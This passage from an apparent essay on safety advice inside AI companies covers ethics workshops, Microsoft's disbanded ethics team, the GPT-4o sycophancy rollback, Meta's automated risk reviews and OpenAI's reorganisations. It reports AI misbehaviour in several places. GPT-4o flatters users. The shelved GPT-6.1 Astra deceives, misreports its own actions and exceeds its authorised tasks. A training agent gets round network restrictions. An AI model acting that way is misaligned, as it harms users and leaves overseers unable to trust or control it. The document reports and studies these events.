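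The researchers were also judging their own programme. All eight people who wrote the 2023 paper listed Google Research as their affiliation. All seven who wrote the 2026 paper had done at least part of the work at Google, and three of them still worked for Google or Google DeepMind and held shares in the parent company. They write that they can't rule out bias in their own favour. Publishing two dozen failures makes their account somewhat more credible, although most of the failures concern how a session can go wrong rather than whether the sessions are worth holding.

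### Before an idea has defenders

A workshop for an existing team starts after someone has chosen the product. In *Making the Right Thing*, Ji-Youn Jung and colleagues looked at how to make that choice. They borrowed from methods that designers and engineers use to pick one option from many, such as voting with stickers or scoring every option against a baseline, and aimed to let a team compare 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. The team weighs each idea's benefits against four risks: that the technology won't work, that the product will lose money, that people won't use it, and that it will do harm.

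When the researchers had AI professionals act this out together, the participants were willing to discuss ethical risks alongside commercial ones and could reach agreement. The researchers also found the participants good at identifying low-risk, high-benefit ideas.

Comparing ideas side by side makes it easier for an adviser to object to one. An adviser who opposes the companion when it is one of twelve ideas is asking the group to build something else, perhaps a companion that never starts a conversation, rather than to stop altogether. Nobody has yet spent a year on the rejected idea, either. However, the adviser can only object to what the description reveals. "A friend who remembers you" could easily pass the two-hour comparison, since the pleading may appear only after training.

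The exercise was a probe, a design research activity meant more to provoke ideas than to test a hypothesis. People in such an exercise can drop an idea without losing anything, but an executive who does so may disappoint an investor. The participants also said that they do not often brainstorm new products, and Jung and colleagues wondered who does. A safety team that wants to advise at this stage would first have to find out where the company chooses which products to build.

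### Who should run the session

Software security specialists have a similar problem, because developers tend to leave security until the end. *DASP* (2022), a framework for getting developers to adopt security practices, cites a finding by Weir and colleagues that security workshops appear to work better when managers run them than when developers or security specialists do. It also notes that developers may not follow security practices that conflict with their assigned team roles. A manager can change developers' roles or give them time for a workshop, which a visiting specialist can't. But managers who agree to run a workshop may lead teams that would have improved anyway.

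For an AI company, this suggests training the product manager to lead the discussion instead of sending a safety specialist to every group. The practice is more likely to last if the manager leads it, because the manager will still be there after the specialist moves on, but this is a guess rather than a finding.

People speak less freely in front of a manager, which is a drawback of having managers run these sessions. In one moral imagination workshop, a senior manager took over early, presented the ethical questions as reasons for decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat during time meant for individual reflection. The junior engineers hardly spoke. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone talked and invited the junior engineers by name to contribute, and by the afternoon they were challenging him. If a manager ran the session alone,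 no facilitator would be there to step in.

A champion could run it too, since champions are already willing, but there is little evidence about them. Five of the 29 people in the sticky-story test were champions, meaning they promoted responsible AI at work without a formal role. Apart from one who skimmed the ordinary stories, they thought hard about whatever they read, and the sticky stories made no clear difference to them. This fits the idea that champions do not need persuading, but five people are too few to prove it, and the test did not measure whether champions persuade anyone else.

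Lange and colleagues, however, report that when one sceptic in a workshop saw the point, others often followed, and that one enthusiastic participant in the role-play was usually enough to get the rest to join in. In the company that Nahar and colleagues observed, the people promoting responsible AI had materials, training and outside experts, but lacked colleagues who believed that it concerned them. The promoters belonged to the governance team, and a champion who shared the project team's deadlines might have been harder to ignore.

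### What each design asks of a product group

| Design | Who defines the problem | When it arrives | What it costs the product group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with coaching | The governance team | During the project, or after it for show | Forms and some meetings |
| Sticky stories | Software suggests harms and the practitioner judges them | When someone fills in a risk assessment | About 17 minutes per person for one part of the form |
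| Moral imagination workshop | The team, with facilitators who challenge it | Mostly at an early stage | One or two days for the whole team |
| Side-by-side assessment of ideas | A group from several professions | Before anyone chooses a product | Up to two hours |

A day-and-a-half moral imagination workshop for twelve people takes 18 person-days, not counting any changes the team later makes to its code. The facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16, because people in groups of more than 20 took part less and made shallower commitments. A large product group would therefore need to hold several workshops or send only some of its people.

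The quicker designs leave more of the thinking to whoever prepared them. Sticky stories take minutes because software has already generated a possible harm, and the reader only has to decide whether it is real. If Schein was right that people defend conclusions they reached themselves, the workshop might be worth the two days it takes. Nobody has compared a workshop with a set of stories in similar teams, so a company has only theory to guide its choice.

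### Who feels free to object

A sceptic could say that all these methods make people talk more, while the same managers still make the decisions and the company still rewards the same things. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this view. It examined what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise a concern without being out of line. Its 16 participants came from four existing teams that had discussed AI ethics before. Three of the teams worked at two large companies, and the fourth was a group of activists.

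Each team played a card game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, for an hour and a half. Players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss the result. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from ordinary discussions at work.

At work, people often kept their concerns to themselves. One woman had heard that she was too negative and now disagreed only about the things she felt most strongly about. Another found it hard to object in a large meeting while the chat filled up with thumbs-up emojis. A participant without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. Several said they would not raise some subjects, such as the exploitation of workers, with a manager in the room.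 The one team that played with its manager present reported no such fear, but its job was to give ethical advice, so it had more practice than most in speaking frankly.

People often limited discussion of concerns indirectly. Colleagues called a worry an edge case or treated it as out of scope. Discussions moved quickly to technical fixes, which left little room to ask whether the company should build the product at all. Even the internal ethics tools narrowed the conversation, since a question about whether a system uses demographic data focuses attention on that data. Any safety team that relies on questionnaires faces this problem. If the companion group's form has no question about emotional dependency, an engineer who is worried about it has to raise it as an extra issue.

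People spoke more freely in the game. One man often discussed safety with his teammates, but he told them for the first time during the game that a robot had killed somebody at a factory where he had worked. But the players felt free because nothing depended on what they said. One player had seen people discuss hypothetical cases openly in training, then become defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly. Their conclusion is easier to believe because one of them had helped to design this game.

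This is a problem for the other methods, since sticky stories and moral imagination workshops are persuasive in large part because they are about the team's own work. The people who read sticky stories were talking to an outside researcher, so they had little reason to be defensive. They might have been less candid in a meeting with their manager. The workshops try to compromise by discussing the team's own technology in a scenario set years ahead. Lange and colleagues found that the further ahead the scenario was set, the harder it was for engineers to connect it to the decisions they had to make that week.

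The sceptic is only partly right. The *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* survey found that some useful changes need no encouragement from management, and most of the changes people reported after reading sticky stories, such as stricter labelling, are of this kind. For these changes, the main obstacle may be a lack of attention. Choosing between early ideas also avoids much of the problem, because none of them has a launch date or advertising budget yet.

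A workshop can even change incentives slightly. If a team adds a responsibility objective to the goals the company tracks, the company can see when the team neglects it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge the risk that teams will turn a serious concern into a task they can easily complete. For example, the companion group could set a goal of reviewing its goodbye messages every quarter and meet it every time without removing the pleading from them.

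Games may help people raise concerns later by showing them which colleagues agree. One player said that the session had shown her "who my allies are in this fight". An engineer who knows that two colleagues share a worry can more easily raise it at the next design meeting, even with the manager present. Widder and colleagues think this is how such games could matter, but they did not follow the teams to see whether anyone spoke up.

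Lange and colleagues write that trust within a team is necessary but not sufficient, and that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values. The companion group could spend two days agreeing that users should be able to leave without being pressured to stay, but if the company still judges the group on daily use, it will abandon the agreement the first week that daily use falls.

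## Cases in which advice was overridden, followed or reorganised

Only a few disputes over safety advice have become public in enough detail to follow, most of them at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In some, the company overruled its advisers or moved them elsewhere. In another, the company shelved a new model because of its advisers' tests.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product groups, while the separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee as saying that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team showed them how to apply the principles, and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed Judgment Call,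 a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might do harm.

In 2022 the team assessed Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E model. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. In its memo, the team relied heavily on the argument that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. Advisers without authority often resort to arguments about brand damage.

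Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Employees say the company adopted neither proposal. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft may have addressed the concerns in some other way. Whether it followed the advice depends on whether its changes made an artist's style harder to copy.

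Also in October, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told its members that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the technology chief, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. He said the team was evolving and more of its work would happen inside individual product teams. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

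Microsoft had a financial reason to move quickly. When it relaunched its search engine with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The team had no authority over launches, and the executive who controlled its staffing was under orders to hurry.

Microsoft said its investment in responsible AI was growing and that over six years it had added people in both product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Even Platformer counted three groups still working on the subject. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone took over the closed team's particular job. Specialists can do that job from inside product groups, but a specialist now employed as a designer may gradually do less safety work without anyone deciding this.

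Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that a company under pressure keeps the office that writes rules, which outsiders can see, and gives up the people who help apply them. Another, innocent explanation is that 30 people can help only a few products, while a rule can apply to all of them.

### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

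Before launch, the update went through several kinds of check:

- Automated tests measured the model's behaviour and its skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, a step that staff informally call a "vibe check".
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mostly at what a malicious user might do with the model.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

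The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some of the designers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance.

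OpenAI followed the numbers despite the designers' unease and launched the new version. It attributes the decision to "we" and does not say who made the final decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), commenting on the account, thought the biggest mistake was to override the vibe checks on the strength of the automated tests and the A/B test. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test measured, among other things, whether users liked the updated model. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test, so the users' approval was partly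 a symptom of the fault and weaker evidence for the update than it seemed.

The designers' unease had the opposite weakness. It came from a different kind of observation, but nobody could say exactly what was wrong. An executive can repeat a percentage in a meeting without having used the model, but to pass on a feeling, they have to trust the person who had it.

It is easier to side with the designers now than it was at the time. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about both of those and about six harmless ones. Their unease is justified only one time in four, so a manager who remembers the false alarms has some reason to discount it. But holding back all eight would stop both harmful updates while needlessly delaying six others. That is worthwhile if a harmful launch does more than three times as much damage as a needless delay. To apply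 this reasoning, a company would need a record of its testers' earlier warnings and of how the updates turned out.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even small updates to users. The first promise matters most for advisers, because someone now has to approve the model's behaviour explicitly and consider the testers' impressions. But it does not give testers a veto or specify how much unease is enough to block a launch, so a model with good metrics could still launch even if two of the ten designers testing it were uneasy.

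### Meta's automated risk review

Until 2025, product teams at Meta needed approval from human risk assessors before they could release a new feature to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR to describe a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the team wanted more feedback.

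One argument for the change is the volume of reviews. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy and compliance, argues that automation leaves experts more time for unfamiliar and serious cases. The software can also flag problems while engineers are still writing the code. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, because people can do only so much. She added that people would need to check the systems.

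Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, agreed that reviews could be streamlined but thought their quality would suffer if the company went too far. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen self-assessments become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, expected more launches with less scrutiny and opposition, and therefore more harm.

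Meta disputed the report. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. He said that people write the rules, software applies them, and anything that the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so much of the procedure is undisputed. The remaining disagreement is over whether a person who wrote a rule last year has made the decision about a feature that the rule clears today.

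The accounts also differ on how risky the automated cases are. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, whereas the documents showed it considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Sherman included AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process. A low-risk decision can arise in a high-risk area, for example when a team changes the colour of a button in teenagers' settings. But the team itself supplies, through the questionnaire, the information used to judge whether the change is harmless.

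Meta said it audits the automated decisions that no person has assessed. If it handled 30,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and wrongly cleared 1% of those, it would make 270 mistakes. An audit of one automated decision in 20 would find about 13 of them, enough to reveal a pattern and correct the rule, but the features wrongly cleared in the other 257 cases would probably already be in use. All these numbers except the 90% are invented. The real error rate would be a better measure of the system than its speed. Even an accurate system would reduce the number of conversations in which experts hear about problems that no questionnaire covers, as the health physicists at Eastern did.

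In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on the corporate compliance blog Radical Compliance, puts the number above 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no number. Protti told employees in a memo that moving from manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. The Radical Compliance post notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. It suggests that Meta might simply have outgrown disorderly procedures after years of heavy hiring, and also raises the possibility that executives use AI as cover for cuts they wanted anyway.

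By March 2026 Protti was describing AI as the core of the programme and manual processes as the fallback. In most cases AI makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy, but it is unclear whether they check every case or only a sample. He claims dramatically better outcomes but gives no figures, so the dispute over quality is about as unresolved as it was in 2025.

### Research and safety under one executive

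In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety advisers without any publicly known dispute over specific advice. Its safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, formerly vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said in a statement that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

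This is reasonable, because if a company releases a model every four weeks and its safety tests take three weeks, an adviser who waits for the finished model leaves one week for fixes.

The objection concerns independence. aidatumpoint's newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. The people who look for reasons to delay a model therefore answer to the people responsible for producing it. If the safety team wants two more weeks of testing and a research team wants to move on, a disagreement between teams with separate executives may have to go to someone above both, whereas if Glaese is responsible for both teams, she can settle it herself, perhaps sensibly, without anyone more senior hearing of it.

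Glaese had led alignment research, so OpenAI put its safety staff under someone with an interest in their subject. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee also remained, providing another way to escalate serious warnings. How much independence the staff lost depends on whether they can go to those bodies without Glaese's agreement.

With this change, OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists teams that the company had dissolved earlier, including Mission Alignment in February 2026, whose former leader resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke. The head of ethics had also left by mid-August, after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds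 senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave jobs for many reasons, so the departures are poor evidence of a quarrel.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Earlier in July, the journalist Chen had noted that the company still had a head of preparedness, hired that year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the newspaper's report and added OpenAI's reply a day later: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

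The newspaper had reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI does not dispute this. The disagreement is about whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. For example, one specialist might find that a model's hacking skills are just below the level that requires extra safeguards, and another might find the same of its ability to improve AI systems, but neither would consider what the model could do with both. Jain could combine the two findings if she has the time and considers it her job.

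### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October and had designed it to do complex work in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with little human help. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

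Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. But it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persisting at a task and staying within limits.

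Jain gave the public explanation, but it is not known who made the decision. The safety team may have recommended it to executives who agreed at once, or there may have been a long argument.

Comparing this case with GPT-4o suggests some reasons why the advisers' finding had more force.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the warning | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off | Worse results than the previous model's |
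| Fault identified before the decision | None specifically | Exceeding permission and misreporting its own work |
| Evidence in favour of release | Automated tests and users' approval | Greater persistence on hard tasks |
| Outcome | Launch, with withdrawal starting four days later | No release |

One reason is that the safety team could compare the model with its predecessor. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse on two safety evaluations. A manager can argue about what score is good enough, but will find it harder to explain to customers why a new model is less honest than the one they already have.

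The fault was also bad for business, because a company that lets an AI agent work on its systems unsupervised needs an accurate report of what the agent did. Customers would soon have complained about it themselves, whereas the first users of the flattering chatbot seemed to like it.

Recent events probably helped as well. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September an agent in training got round network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, and other work involving tools, on its most capable models. The agent in that incident was a different model, but an executive who had just dealt with it would have needed little persuading that a model that ignores its limits is dangerous. The same test results might have had less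 influence a year earlier.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's organisational changes also contributed to the decision. The company had promised in 2025 to let deception block a launch, and in July 2026 to give safety staff an earlier role. The decision is consistent with both promises working, but a frightened company might have made the same decision without either. The warning also still arrived late, after OpenAI had built the model and planned its release.

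The decision may prove to be a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to investigate what made the model worse while it continues to refine the underlying system, which could become part of later versions. A delay for that purpose would be a proper use of safety advice. But outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the decision was, because OpenAI did not identify the two evaluations or give the passing scores.

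### Resignation and dismissals in October

Within days of the Astra announcement, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published an essay about why he had quit. He argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that the problem is the company's culture, which another rule would not fix. He wants AI laboratories to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human errors. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

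At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He had also warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes this is why he lost his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI instead cited how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

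OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired safety researchers had described. They insisted that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI declined to discuss the evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal, but it means outsiders cannot tell who is right.

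Whichever account of the dismissals is right, other advisers may conclude that it is dangerous to object or to consult an outside expert, even when consulting one is part of their job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They ask for well-defined internal procedures. A written rule about what advisers may tell outsiders would help in either case, and OpenAI should want one if its policies are as clear as it says.

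Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was among the outside assessors the company admitted in November.

### How disputes become public

Most of these cases became public because an organisation changed, a product failed or an employee left. When a manager quietly accepts an adviser's suggestion, none of these things happens, and neither side has much reason to publicise the advice.

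Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often advisers win. Suppose advisers and product groups have 1,000 serious disputes in a year and the advisers win 700. If 1% of the wins and 5% of the defeats become public, outsiders hear about seven wins and 15 defeats. They would conclude that advisers lose about two-thirds of disputes, when the true figure is 30%.

But many defeats are quiet too, so advisers don't necessarily do better than they appear to. A product group can ignore a warning, launch, and have nothing go wrong, or nothing that anyone traces to the launch. If only 0.5% of defeats became public, the same calculation would make advisers look more successful than they are.

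Companies choose which successes to publicise, and OpenAI had reasons to talk about Astra. Its agents had caused a series of incidents, and a cancelled launch is good evidence of caution to show regulators and customers. This doesn't make the test results false, but a company is less likely to give a press interview about a model it released over its advisers' objections.

The critics also have interests. Microsoft's former ethics staff naturally thought their team's work was important, and Meta's anonymous critics included people who did the kind of work the company was automating. Anonymity protects employees who could not otherwise speak, but it means readers cannot tell what a critic saw first-hand. Someone who had left Meta three years earlier may have been describing a review process that no longer existed.

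Many articles can also rest on very little reporting. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) relies on Platformer for its account of the closure, most of the coverage of Glaese's promotion repeats Wired, and the details about Astra come largely from one *Wall Street Journal* report. Constantin's article on the preparedness team also began by repeating existing reporting, and the publication now concedes in an editor's note that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

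Some of the evidence is better than this. Platformer obtained audio of Montgomery's meeting, so the report of his remarks about pressure does not depend on anyone's memory. Facts that both sides accept, such as Meta's questionnaire and the division of OpenAI's preparedness work, are probably safe to believe. OpenAI's statement that it overrode its own testers is credible because it embarrasses the company. Its explanation deserves more caution, since the company attributes the mistake to gaps in its tests and does not discuss whether anyone was in a hurry.

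Platformer also mentions that when a safety team spells out a risk, its warning may become public in a lawsuit. Advisers who know this have a reason to call a product manager instead of writing a memo. If the manager takes the advice, the company may avoid both the harm and the lawsuit, and journalists and researchers will find no record of the advice.
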